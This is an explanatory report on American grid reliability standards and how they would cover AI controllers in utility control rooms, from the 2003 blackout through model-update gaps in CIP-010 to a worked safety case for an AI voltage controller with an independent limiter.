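At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, and its software moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program remained stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to refresh.

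Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every program running. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not ask the control room whether they were back. They first heard about the alarm problem at 15:42, when an operator told them.

By then FirstEnergy had lost three major lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. All three had touched overgrown trees, and none was carrying more than its rated load. A neighbouring utility had called at 14:32 about a brief failure on one of the lines, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report.

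MISO, which coordinated reliability across the region, should have been a second safeguard. But one of its analysts had switched off the automatic runs of its monitoring software to fix a data error, then gone to lunch without switching them back on. The software was not fully working again until 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reported that the bug was in about four million lines of code. The manufacturer, GE, said the software had run for more than three million hours without showing the fault, and doubted that more testing would have found it. But a simple check that alarms were still arriving could have warned the operators 51 minutes before the first of the three transmission lines failed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blamed the decisions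 of the people and organisations involved.

### From voluntary rules to federal law

NERC had reliability rules in 2003, but they were voluntary, and the task force found that companies had broken several of them. It recommended, "first and foremost", that governments make the rules mandatory and back them with substantial penalties. Congress did this in August 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

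Under section 215, FERC certifies an organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. It chose NERC in 2006, and the first standards became binding in June 2007. Once FERC has approved a standard, either NERC or FERC can enforce it (FERC, 2026). FERC can also send a standard back to NERC, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but FERC can't write the text itself.

The law covers only the bulk power system, which in practice mostly means equipment at 100 kilovolts or more, and it does not apply in Alaska or Hawaii. It lets NERC and FERC set standards to prevent instability and cascading failures, but gives them no authority over the safety of electric facilities. If an AI controller started a wildfire without disturbing the wider grid, the accident would be a matter for the state. So NERC could demand evidence that a controller won't destabilise the grid, but not a complete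 safety case.

### How NERC makes a standard

Anyone can propose a standard by filing a request with NERC. If NERC's Standards Committee accepts it, a team drawn mostly from the industry writes a draft and posts it for comment, usually for 45 days, with a ballot at the end. The voters belong to ten groups, including transmission owners, generating companies, large customers and regulators. To pass, a draft needs a turnout of three-quarters of the registered voters and two-thirds of the vote, weighted by group.

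A final ballot normally follows. NERC can skip it if the previous ballot reached 85% approval, the team has answered the objections, and no more changes are planned. NERC's board then adopts the standard and files it with FERC.

The companies that must obey a standard therefore have a lot of influence over it. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), support for a new version of the standard on protecting substations from physical attack was 12% in July 2024, 47% that November, 57% in July 2025 and 79% in May 2026. Another project, on reporting sudden losses of solar and similar generation, began in May 2023, won only 32% in its first ballot and passed with 91% in January 2026. If NERC proposed a strict standard for AI on its own initiative, the standard could easily take three years to pass.

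NERC writes standards faster when FERC orders them, but companies still get time to comply. In June 2025, FERC ordered NERC to extend its rules on monitoring computer networks for intruders, and the new version passed its final ballot in March 2026 with 87% in favor. It takes effect on 1 October 2029, more than four years after FERC's order, according to *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026).

The fastest recent case concerns the electricity that data centres use. Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, reports that FERC demanded standards for large computing loads in July 2026. FERC set a deadline of 31 December, and the standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*. NERC had a head start because it had been analysing sudden disconnections of such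 loads since 2022.

NERC can also issue an alert, which takes much less time than a standard. In April 2026 its board approved one that listed essential actions on computing loads and asked grid companies how they were carrying out those actions. Companies have to answer this kind of alert, but NERC can't fine them for not taking the actions. NERC could also use an alert to find out which AI systems control the bulk power system.

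NERC may soon change how it develops standards. It plans to retire the Standards Committee and bring new rules to its board in spring 2027. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the main proposals, including twice-yearly priority setting, simpler balloting and a faster route for urgent standards.

### Audits and penalties

NERC leaves most enforcement to six regional entities, listed in Certrec's *A Primer on NERC's Reliability Standards*. At least once every three years, they audit the organisations that run the grid from minute to minute. They audit other companies according to risk. Auditors ask for evidence such as operator logs, written procedures and test records. Companies also report many of their own violations. FERC's staff carry out audits too, and in October 2026 FERC published lessons from that year's audits of compliance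 with the cyber security standards.

A regional entity can propose a penalty, which NERC and then FERC may review. The maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Most penalties are far smaller, but Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. An engineer had switched off two layers of automatic protection while looking for a fault in a substation.

These are audits in the full sense, because outsiders carry them out and the company must hand over its records. But auditors check only whether a company has met the standards, so they would have no reason to examine an AI system that no standard covers. They also can't penalise the vendor that built it.

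### Approval before service

A remedial action scheme is a control system that automatically acts on the grid when it detects conditions its designers have specified. If a storm takes out a major line carrying hydropower from the Pacific Northwest to California, for example, a scheme may shut down some of the generators within a fraction of a second so that the remaining lines don't overload. There is no time for anyone to approve the action. Closed-loop AI would also act without approval, although remedial action schemes usually follow fixed rules. A scheme that acts at the wrong moment can cause the kind of blackout it was meant to prevent.

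For years, no enforceable standard required anyone outside the company to review these schemes. FERC refused to enforce NERC's first attempt because it left blanks for regional bodies to fill in and gave duties to the wrong organisations (Henneberg and Erwin, *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*). NERC submitted a replacement, PRC-012-2, in August 2016 (Balch & Bingham, *NERC Submits Reliability Standard PRC-012-2*, 2016). FERC approved it thirteen months later (*Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard*, 2017), and it took effect on 1 January 2021. Coyne's August 2026 list of upcoming standards includes no successor to it or to the standards on backup control centres, alarms and operators discussed below.

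Two outside bodies have duties under PRC-012-2. The reliability coordinator has the highest operating authority over a large area of the grid, as MISO does in much of the Midwest. The planning coordinator studies how the grid will perform under future conditions. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the scheme's purpose, design and testing method | Owner | Before the scheme enters service, changes its function or retires |
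| Review the scheme and reply in writing | Reliability coordinator | Four months, unless both sides agree on another date |
| Resolve every reliability problem and obtain approval | Owner | Before the change goes ahead |
| Evaluate the scheme again | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate | Owner | 120 days after the event |
| Submit a plan to correct any deficiency | Owner | Six months after learning of it |
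| Test the whole scheme | Owner | At least every six years, or 12 for schemes with limited impact |
| Update the database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | At least every 12 months |

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) aims to ensure that these schemes do not introduce "unintentional or unacceptable reliability risks". Every five years, the planning coordinator checks that each scheme still solves the problem it was built for and does not interfere with other automatic systems. The evaluation also covers the failure of a single component. If a malfunction sets off the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable, with voltages and line loads within their limits. If a component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standards require.

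A company can meet the second test by installing duplicate equipment. It can also arrange to disconnect more generation than necessary, so that the scheme still works if one generator doesn't respond, or rely on operators to step in if they have enough time. Limited-impact schemes, which could not cause a cascade or instability even if they failed, are exempt from both tests.

After a scheme operates, its owner must check whether the right conditions triggered it, it responded as designed, it solved the problem and it had any harmful side effects, then send the findings to the reliability coordinator. The same applies if the scheme should have acted but didn't, which is important because a missed action leaves no obvious trace.

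PRC-012-2 is the closest thing to a safety case in American utility regulation. The owner has to explain in writing what the scheme is for and why it won't endanger the grid, and another party can stop it from entering service. But an AI controller could meet these requirements and still be dangerous.

The evaluation covers the conditions the scheme was designed for, which is reasonable when the logic is a short list of rules. But a model trained on data may respond to a situation that nobody anticipated. The standard does not require an estimate of how often the model would respond wrongly in such situations, or an account of how the company developed or tested the software.

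The rule on single components also works better for hardware than for software. A company that runs the same model on two computers can safely lose one of them, but both copies will make the same mistake when they receive the same data. FirstEnergy's backup server failed similarly, because it took over the stalled program along with everything else.

The review is not always independent either. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, is a reliability coordinator and also owns transmission lines in its area. When one organisation has both roles, one department may be reviewing another's work.

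The deadlines are also long. For schemes that already existed in 2021, the first evaluations under the new standard were due by 1 January 2026 and the first full tests by 1 January 2027. Six years is a long time to leave an AI controller without a full test, though the wait may be acceptable for equipment that stays the same for decades.

### Backup control centres

NERC's standard EOP-008-2, *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, requires the organisations that operate the grid to have a plan for losing their main control centre, for example in a fire. The plan must cover the backup's monitoring tools, data links, communications, power supply and security, and specify who decides when to switch to it. The backup must be fully working within two hours, and the plan must describe what staff will do in the meantime.

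The main and backup systems must not depend on each other, and the organisation must test the plan every year. The test must measure how long the switch to the backup takes and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. These requirements were already in the previous version, NERC's *EOP-008-1*. An organisation that expects to be without its main or backup system for more than six months must send its regional entity a plan for restoring it.

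This standard comes closer than any other to requiring fallback capacity. It covers equipment, procedures and authority, and it requires the organisation to show once a year that they work. A commission that wanted utilities to be able to run without AI could copy most of its structure.

But the standard deals with losing a control centre or its equipment, not with software that gives bad answers. It requires the organisation to keep the backup consistent with the main control centre, so a company that used an AI system at one would probably install it at the other. The annual test would then show that staff could use the AI from a different building, but not that they could manage without it. The ban on dependence doesn't solve this problem either, because two separate copies of a program can share a bug without depending on each other.

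A two-hour limit for moving to a backup could also be too long. At FirstEnergy, about 112 minutes passed between the last valid alarm and the start of the cascade. The company could have noticed the failure immediately, started a move that met the limit, and still not have finished when the cascade began. It would have done better to keep its operators in place and have them monitor the screens manually.

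### Alarms and data quality

The standards that respond most directly to FirstEnergy's failure did not take effect until April 2018, nearly 15 years after the blackout. TOP-010-1(i) requires the companies that operate transmission lines, and those that keep supply and demand in balance, to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* puts the same duty on reliability coordinators. When NERC asked FERC to approve the two standards, it included the 2003 blackout report among the evidence it had considered.

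A typical monitor checks for a signal from the alarm program at regular intervals and warns the operators by a separate route if the signal stops. The monitor has to check that alarms are getting through. After the restart, FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed every program running, although the alarm program was doing nothing useful.

The two standards also cover the quality of data and analysis. Operators need accurate readings to judge what would happen if another line failed. Each organisation must therefore have criteria for the quality of its real-time data, show operators when the data is poor, and address the cause. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must do the same for their analysis. If MISO had followed such a procedure in 2003, its operators would have known that their picture of the grid was out of date.

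These rules would be a useful part of a safety case for AI, since they require a company to monitor its software and tell operators when not to trust it. But they do not require fallback capacity, and nobody outside the company has to approve the criteria, so a company could set a generous error limit and comply by staying within it.

The alarm rule also covers only processor failures. Suppose a storm sets off 300 alarms in a minute, and an AI system picks out the five that seem most urgent. If it leaves out the most important one, the software is still running normally, so the monitor would not detect a failure. The operators would be in much the same position as FirstEnergy's, but the five alarms they could see would also suggest that the system was working.

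### Certified operators

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard (PER-003-2) requires organisations that run the grid to fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep by continuing their training. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre who operates the grid or directs its operation, so software can't hold the certificate.

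This guarantees that a qualified person is in the control room, which any fallback plan would need, but not that the person approves what the software does. Automatic generation control has adjusted the output of power plants every few seconds for decades while certified operators watched. FirstEnergy also lost automatic generation control in 2003, apparently without making the blackout worse.

PER-003-2 also doesn't set a minimum number of operators. If AI took over most of the routine work, a company could cut a shift from six people to two and still comply, as long as both were certified. Those two might not be able to do the work of six if the AI failed. Another standard, PER-005-2, requires training for the tasks that matter to reliability, but each company writes its own list of tasks. A company might drop a task from the list once AI had taken it over, and its operators would gradually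 forget how to do it.

### Which rules would cover AI today?

None of these standards exempts AI, so a model that does the same job as older software is subject to the same rules. The table applies the standards to some plausible uses.

| What the AI does | Standard that applies | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down generators when particular lines fail | PRC-012-2 | Outside approval before service, then regular evaluation and testing |
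| Works out for itself when to reconfigure the grid | Possibly PRC-012-2 | The same, if the conditions count as "predetermined" |
| Adjusts voltage equipment within one substation, or a generator's output | PRC-012-2 does not apply | No approval from the reliability coordinator |
| Sorts alarms in a control room | TOP-010-1(i) or IRO-018-1(i) | A warning to operators if alarm processing fails |
| Estimates the current state of the grid | TOP-010-1(i) or IRO-018-1(i) | Checks on data and analysis, using the organisation's own criteria |
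| Reviews outage requests for the next day, like CAISO's Genie | Neither, because both cover only real-time work | No checks under these standards |
| Takes over part of an operator's job | PER-003-2 | A certified person in each remaining real-time position |
| Controls local power lines, gas pipelines or water pumps | None | Whatever the state or another agency requires |

The second row is the most worrying. NERC's glossary defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined" conditions on the grid. That fits a rule such as "if these two lines fail, disconnect that power plant". A company could argue that the definition doesn't cover a model that has learned from data when to act, because nobody set the conditions in advance. The most flexible controllers, whose behaviour is hardest to predict, would then have the best chance of avoiding review. A reliability coordinator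 could reply that the company determined the conditions when it trained the model, but nobody appears to have tested either argument.

The exclusions in the third row also made more sense before AI. NERC left out local voltage controls and generator controls because they were numerous, simple and well understood. A company could now replace hundreds of them with copies of one model. Each copy would fall outside PRC-012-2 because it would control only its own substation. But a shared fault could make all the copies act wrongly at once, with the same effect on the grid as a large remedial action scheme acting wrongly.

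NERC could close both gaps by changing its definition to cover any automatic system that could cause a cascade, whatever method it uses to select its actions. This would be much less work than writing a new AI standard, although it would still need a ballot and FERC's approval.

Other standards would apply to some of these systems, including CIP-010 on changes to software and settings. Reliability coordinators can also direct other companies to act when the grid is in danger, so one of them could order a utility to switch off an AI controller whether or not PRC-012-2 covered it. But the coordinator would first have to know that the controller existed and was causing the problem, and in 2003 MISO did not have a clear picture of FirstEnergy's grid until two minutes before the cascade.

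## Do those standards fit AI that changes after approval?

Most reliability standards are written as if equipment will keep behaving as it did when it was approved, but an AI system may not. A vendor can retrain the model on newer data or replace it, and the same program will then give operators different advice. Such a change could go unrecorded under CIP-010, NERC's main standard on software changes. Even when a company does record a new model, the standard requires it to check the model's effect on computer security but not the model's advice.

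### What NERC and FERC have published on AI

NERC was optimistic about AI in its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024. It thought AI might help control voltage, restore power and manage flows on lines. It also suggested that AI could adjust the settings of protective equipment, which people now change themselves, and let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. NERC called these views preliminary, and its sources included a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated text. The risks it mentioned were higher electricity demand and cybersecurity threats. It didn't discuss the risk of bad advice from AI.

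In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, with an industry survey and a chapter on human factors (how people work with the software). It said operators should have the final input on actions that AI generates. This is in some tension with the idea from April, because a junior operator who relies on AI to do a senior operator's job may have the final say but will often not know when to use it.

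White papers are not binding, so if a company let AI switch lines without approval, ignoring the white paper would not be a violation, and auditors would have no reason to raise it. The field has also changed a lot since the survey, which predates CAISO's pilot of the Genie agents.

Neither NERC nor FERC appears to have issued a binding rule on AI in control rooms since then, though two events in 2026 may lead to one. FERC's staff held a conference on grid software on 7 and 8 July. According to FERC's *Supplemental Notice of Technical Conference on Increasing Market and Planning Efficiency* (2026), one panel covered technologies that get more capacity out of existing lines, and the other covered demand forecasting. AI came up in individual talks on the second day, but no session dealt with how to oversee it. Later that year, the National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence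 in the Electricity System* (2026) announced an October workshop on safely integrating AI, including AI agents.

One of the July talks described a model built by researchers at MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, which gets demand forecasts from several vendors. The model learns when each vendor tends to be wrong and weights the forecasts accordingly, hour by hour. In a test on a limited period of past data, it cut the average error by 14% and the error at peak hours by more than 40%. But if a vendor replaces its forecasting model, the error patterns MISO's model has learned for that vendor may no longer hold, even though MISO has changed nothing.

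### How CIP-010 tracks changes

CIP-010 belongs to NERC's group of standards on computer security. The version now in force, NERC's *CIP-010-4*, applies to systems that a company has classed as having a high or medium impact on the grid. High-impact systems are mostly at the largest control centres. For each system, the company has to keep a "baseline configuration", which lists:

- the operating system or firmware, with its version
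- commercial and open-source applications, with their versions
- custom software
- open network ports
- security patches

The company must authorise and document any change to an item on the list. It must work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect, such as firewalls or passwords, and confirm afterwards that they still work. It then has 30 days to update the baseline. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change before using it, where that is technically feasible, and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

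NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-4* (2020) explains that a change to any item in the baseline triggers this process, which implies that changes outside the baseline do not.

### A new model behind the same version number

Suppose a control room uses version 4.2 of a program that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines. The program runs on the company's own servers as part of a high-impact system. One night the vendor loads a new model file into it. The next afternoon a line reaches 97% of its limit. The old model would have recommended cutting a nearby power plant's output by 80 megawatts, but the new one recommends taking a different line out of service to redirect the flow.

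The new advice may be better, but it may also overload a third line that the old advice would have left alone. Either way, the baseline hasn't changed. The operating system and open ports are the same, the program is still version 4.2, and nobody has installed a patch. CIP-010-4 therefore doesn't clearly require anyone to authorise or test the new model, and the 35-day check would find no change.

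An auditor could object that the model file is software. NERC's 2020 rationale gives this some support, because it says software a company installs on purpose could count as custom if it is neither commercial nor open source. But the standard requires version numbers only for operating systems, firmware, and commercial and open-source applications. A company could list "line relief model" under custom software once, replace the model every month, and argue that the entry was still correct.

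*AI Change Management for Utilities*, written by Keirsten Brager for the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber to introduce a conference talk in September 2026, warns utilities that some changes may never enter their approval process. For example, a vendor might update a model or turn on a new feature in an approved product, or an employee might connect an approved tool to new data. The wording of CIP-010-4 mostly supports this, but whether a change bypasses approval depends on how it arrives.

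| Change | Does the baseline change? | What CIP-010-4 requires |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor supplies the new model as version 4.3 of the program | Yes | Authorisation and security checks, plus a security test on high-impact systems |
| The vendor loads a new model file into version 4.2 | Probably not | Probably nothing |
| The model retrains itself on the company's data | Probably not | Probably nothing |
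| The vendor replaces a model that runs on its own servers | No, if the company's own software stays the same | Nothing |
| The vendor turns on a feature that was already installed | Only if this opens a port or adds software | Usually nothing |
| An employee connects the program to new data | Only if this opens a port or adds software | Usually nothing |

The first row shows a bigger problem than the missing entries, which is that none of the required checks covers the quality of the model's advice. If the vendor calls its new model version 4.3, the company must authorise it and, where the vendor provides a way to do so, confirm that the file came from the vendor and hasn't been tampered with. It must then check that its firewalls, passwords and other security controls still work. A model could pass all of these checks and still recommend opening the wrong line.

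This is a reasonable limit for a security standard. CIP-010 exists to stop unauthorised changes that could let someone compromise the grid's computers. A vendor's genuine update may harm the grid without being a security problem.

A company could go beyond the standard by listing each model in its baseline with a unique identifier, so that any replacement triggers the approval process. It could also run the old and new models on the same 1,000 past overloads and compare their recommendations. If the recommendations differed in 60 cases and an engineer spent 15 minutes on each, the review would take 15 hours. That is little work for learning how the new model differs before operators depend on it, although the comparison wouldn't test how the model responds to conditions unlike those past overloads.

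### The version that applies from 2028

In March 2026, FERC approved a new version of CIP-010 and ten other security standards in its *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Their main purpose is to let companies use virtualization, in which several software-based computers share the same hardware.

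NERC's *CIP-010-5* no longer requires a baseline, though companies can still keep one. They must now authorise any change that affects how their security controls behave, and each company defines which changes those are. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains that the old rule had led companies to concentrate on documenting past changes. The old rule also assumed that each program was installed on a particular machine, whereas newer systems may start a program on whichever server is free and update it automatically.

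For AI, the new version resolves some of the doubtful cases the wrong way. Under the current standard, an auditor can argue that a new model file belongs in the baseline. From 2028, the company could answer that the file changes what the program recommends but doesn't change any security controls. Version 4.3 would be more likely to go through the process, because the standard gives software updates as an example of changes that may affect security.

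Anti-malware programs offer a close parallel. They regularly receive new "signatures", which are data that help them recognise malicious files. The drafting team meant the new version of the standard to cover changes to how a program gets signatures, but not the signatures themselves. A company could similarly reason that it needs to authorise the channel through which a vendor sends new models, but not each model.

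New data can do a lot of damage even when the program stays the same. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file of detection data that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A crash is obvious, but a slight decline in the quality of a model's advice may go unnoticed for months.

CIP-010-5 also accepts a record that authorises a system to make changes automatically. This suits routine patching, but the record could cover much more if the system were an AI agent. At FERC's July conference, researchers from Argonne National Laboratory presented an agent that answers grid planning questions by writing and running its own code. That agent does planning studies, not real-time operations, but a company that used a similar one in a control room might try to authorise it once and let it write new scripts all day.

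NERC could add model updates to CIP-010, but its standards on real-time data and analysis may be a better place for them. Those standards already require companies to have criteria for the quality of some of their analysis. NERC could require a company to check its AI against those criteria whenever the model changes and to tell operators about the change before their next shift.

### When advice becomes control

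The standards treat recommendations differently from automatic actions. PRC-012-2's approval process covers a system that disconnects a power plant by itself, but not one that recommends that an operator disconnect it. A company could therefore avoid the review by having an operator press a button to carry out the system's recommendation.

Advisory AI may also fall outside the security standards. NERC's glossary limits them mainly to equipment that could harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes if it became unavailable, worked badly or was misused. A company could argue that its operators would manage without the AI, and that bad advice could cause harm only if a person acted on it.

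That argument is weak for a tool that operators use in an emergency, because bad advice could easily cause harm within 15 minutes if followed. NERC's guidance also lists operators' awareness of current grid conditions among the functions to consider when classifying systems. The argument is much stronger for a tool like Genie that reviews the next day's outages. A model on a vendor's servers is harder to classify, since the standards assume equipment that the company can monitor and patch itself.

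How much protection the person provides depends on how often they would catch a mistake. In its 2025 paper, ERCOT describes decision support systems that give operators real-time recommendations so they can decide faster "during critical moments". Operators also have the least time to check the advice in those moments.

Suppose a model makes 200 recommendations a day and 1% of them are wrong. One operator checks carefully, catches 90% of the wrong ones and accepts all the good ones. Another has stopped checking and rejects 2% of recommendations roughly at random. Then the vendor updates the model, and the share of wrong recommendations rises to 3%.

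| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per day | 2 | 6 |
| Careful operator: wrong ones accepted per day | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Careful operator: acceptance rate | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| Inattentive operator: wrong ones accepted per day | 1.96 | 5.88 |
| Inattentive operator: acceptance rate | 98% | 98% |

If the operator is inattentive, the grid is almost as exposed as it would be if the AI acted alone, even though the company would still describe the system as advisory and the operator would have the final input that NERC's white paper recommends.

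The careful operator accepts more of the old model's recommendations than the inattentive one does. After the update, the careful operator starts to reject more of the advice, while the inattentive one keeps accepting it at the same rate. A company that tracks acceptance rates should therefore worry more about a rate that never changes than about one that falls after an update.

A more direct test is to put wrong recommendations into a training simulator and count how many each operator catches. This would slightly overstate how many they catch in normal work, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested. If operators caught only a few of the planted mistakes, the company should treat the AI as closed-loop, even if the manual describes it differently.

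Operators also can't check steps they don't see. In another of the July talks, GE Vernova, which makes grid software, described using AI to speed up the calculation that decides which power plants to run. The calculation has to respect thousands of grid limits, most of which make no difference on a given day. The AI predicts which limits can be left out, and this cut the solving time by up to 87%. If it left out a limit that mattered, the operator would see only the finished schedule. Software can check that schedule against the full set of limits, which would be a much better safeguard than asking a person to approve it.

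NERC could redraw the line between advice and control by requiring a review of any AI tool that could cause a cascade, whether the tool acts directly or an operator follows its advice by mistake. Companies would probably object that operators have relied on computer analysis for decades without such reviews, and that a four-month wait could keep a helpful tool out of the control room. That objection is fair for older software that solves known equations, since engineers can repeat the calculation by another method. NERC could exempt that software and review only models that learned their behaviour from data. For updates to a model that has already passed, a comparison on past cases might be enough.

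### How quickly could NERC write a rule?

NERC can develop standards quickly. Its new standards for data centres and other large computing loads passed their final ballot about three months after FERC's order of July 2026, and NERC filed them in November, ahead of FERC's deadline. CIP-010-5 took far longer. According to NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the project began in March 2016, the first ballot was held in early 2021, and the final draft is dated April 2024.

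FERC's deadline accounts for part of the difference. FERC had set much longer deadlines before, such as the 18 months it gave NERC to produce the changes under a recent rule on security risks from suppliers.

But a deadline works only if people already know roughly what to write, and NERC had a head start from its earlier analysis of computing loads. The danger had also already occurred in July 2024, when about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load in northern Virginia dropped off the grid after a transmission line fault. Engineers could measure it by recording how far the voltage fell and how much load disconnected.

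Political pressure was also strong. ReliabilityFirst's *State Energy Insights* (2025) reported that FERC's commissioners discussed the risks from data centres at the start of their reliability conference in October 2025. In June 2026, after a request from the Energy Secretary, FERC issued six orders on connecting large loads. The orders gave regional grid operators 30 days to report on how they would secure enough generation, according to American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* (2026). Many of the companies voting on NERC's standards were also worried about equipment they did not own.

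Little of this applies to AI in control rooms so far. FERC could set a deadline just as easily, but there is no well-known case of AI advice causing a blackout, no full list of the AI in use, and no agreed way to measure whether a model's advice is good enough. The companies that vote on a standard would also be voting to restrict their own software. A serious accident would probably change this quickly, as the 2003 blackout did for voluntary standards. Even without an accident, NERC could begin the groundwork by using an alert to ask companies what mistakes their AI makes.

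A narrow rule would be easier to write. NERC could require companies to record which model they are running, authorise each replacement, and compare the new model with the old one on past cases. The comparison wouldn't need an agreed measure of good advice, because engineers would review only the cases where the two models disagree.

Even a rule that NERC wrote quickly could be years from taking effect. NERC filed CIP-010-5 in July 2024, FERC approved it 20 months later, and companies then got about two years to prepare. If NERC wrote an AI rule in four months and the later stages took as long as they did for CIP-010-5, the process would take about four years. A vendor that updated its model every three months would release around 16 versions in that time. FERC can review a standard faster and allow companies less time to prepare, and it would have good reason to do both for a rule that mainly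 requires record-keeping and a comparison test.

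## What would a safety case for AI in a utility contain?

A safety case is meant to establish whether a model is safe enough to run, whereas comparing a new model with the old one shows only what has changed. Nuclear sites in Britain have needed safety cases for decades, and nuclear regulators there and in North America have begun to work out what a safety case for AI should contain.

One example is the voltage-control AI that the hypothetical electric company wanted to pay for in stages. The company has 100 feeders, the local lines that run from a substation to customers' streets. At the start of each feeder, a tap changer with 33 positions, about 0.75 volts apart, raises or lowers the voltage. American homes should normally receive between 114 and 126 volts.

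A tap changer usually follows a simple local rule. The AI would instead read sensors along every feeder and choose new tap positions every five minutes without human approval. This could save energy, because many appliances use less power at the low end of the allowed voltage range. NERC's standards do not cover local feeders, so the state commission would have to ask for the safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

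In June 2026 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation issued new guidance for its inspectors, *Safety cases*. Under the guidance, inspectors should be able to follow a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is a statement the operator must be able to show is true. The evidence is the tests, calculations and operating records that support it, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough. The table applies these parts to the voltage controller.

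| Part | Voltage controller |
|---|---|
| Scope | One version of the model, on 100 named feeders in their normal layout |
| Claim | The AI will not leave any customer outside 114 to 126 volts for more than five minutes |
| Argument | A separate device blocks dangerous steps and disconnects the AI if the voltage stays wrong, so customers do not depend on the AI being right |
| Evidence | Tests of the device, records from a trial, and staff drills |
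| Operating limits | One step at a time; the AI stays off while crews are rerouting a feeder |
| Conditions that reopen the case | A new model or data source, a lot of new rooftop solar, or more blocked requests than the company expected |

A company could easily file 500 pages of test results and a claim that the AI is safe, without an argument connecting the two. The commission then could not tell whether the results apply to a hot evening in August. The British guidance does not require a particular format or diagram, as long as the reasoning is clear. Under the guidance, the operator should also point out the weak parts of its own case.

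The operator has to own the safety case, even if consultants write it, because legal responsibility stays with the operator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) warns that a vendor may cite intellectual property as a reason to withhold test data or performance figures from a customer, so a utility should write the right to this evidence into the contract before signing.

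British nuclear operators must also reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means comparing a design with its alternatives. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, similarly recommends the simplest technology that can do the job. Utilities have long had rule-based software for controlling voltage. If that software would save nearly as much energy, the company would struggle to justify the AI.

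A British operator normally reviews the whole safety case at least every ten years and updates it whenever the plant changes. A vendor might replace an AI model every few months, so the conditions for reopening the case matter more than the scheduled review.

### The hazard, and equipment that limits it

The main hazard is that the AI leaves customers with the wrong voltage. High voltage can damage electronics, while low voltage can make the motors in refrigerators and air conditioners overheat. The same model controls all 100 feeders, so one mistake could affect every customer at once.

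The three nuclear regulators sort AI by how much it does without people and how serious a failure would be. The hardest cases are systems that act before anyone can check them and could do serious harm. In these cases, either the AI has to work properly or something more reliable has to contain its mistakes. The regulators found no method for estimating how likely an AI component is to fail, which makes it very hard to rely on the AI working properly. They suggest using conventional equipment to limit its output, so that people can rely on the whole system instead of the AI.

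In the example, that equipment is a limiter, a small device that sits between the AI and the tap changer. It has its own voltage sensors, one at the substation and two at the far end of the feeder. It lets the tap changer move only one position at a time, and it blocks any step down when a sensor reads below 115 volts and any step up when a sensor reads above 125.

The sensors at the far end are essential because a limiter that measured only the substation voltage could miss low voltage at the last house. On a hot evening, the voltage might fall by 6 volts between the two, so if the AI chose 119 volts at the substation, the last house would get 113.

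The AI could also cause harm by doing nothing. If demand rises through the evening and the AI never raises the voltage, the limiter has no request to block. So the limiter also disconnects the AI when any sensor reads outside 114 to 126 volts for two minutes, and the tap changer goes back to its local rule.

The limiter's great advantage is that engineers can test it completely. The tap changer can be in any of 33 positions, the AI can request any of the 33, and each of the three sensors can read low, normal or high. That makes 33 × 33 × 27, or 29,403 combinations. At one per second, testing the blocking rules on all of them would take about eight hours. Engineers could not test the AI this way, because it takes in thousands of readings, each with many possible values. The three nuclear regulators concluded that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe.

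The consultancy Adelard recommends a similar design in two reports for the British regulator. Its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes starting with AI that has "limited control", with hard limits on what it can do and conventional monitors to catch most failures, and introducing fully autonomous systems later. Adelard also warns that limits can be so strict that the AI is no better than ordinary equipment. For example, if the company allowed the AI to move the voltage by only one volt in total, the AI would be very safe but would save almost nothing.

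One of the regulator's own test projects combines AI with a separate check. Workers at British nuclear sites sort radioactive waste by hand and check it with radiation detectors, and so far they have put nothing in the wrong category. An AI that recognises items on camera gets only about 80% of them right, which would be unacceptable by itself. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the plan is for a gamma detector that uses no AI to check each item the AI identifies. The aim is to sort faster without making mistakes, but the project has not yet shown that this is possible.

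### American rules on shared software faults and plant changes

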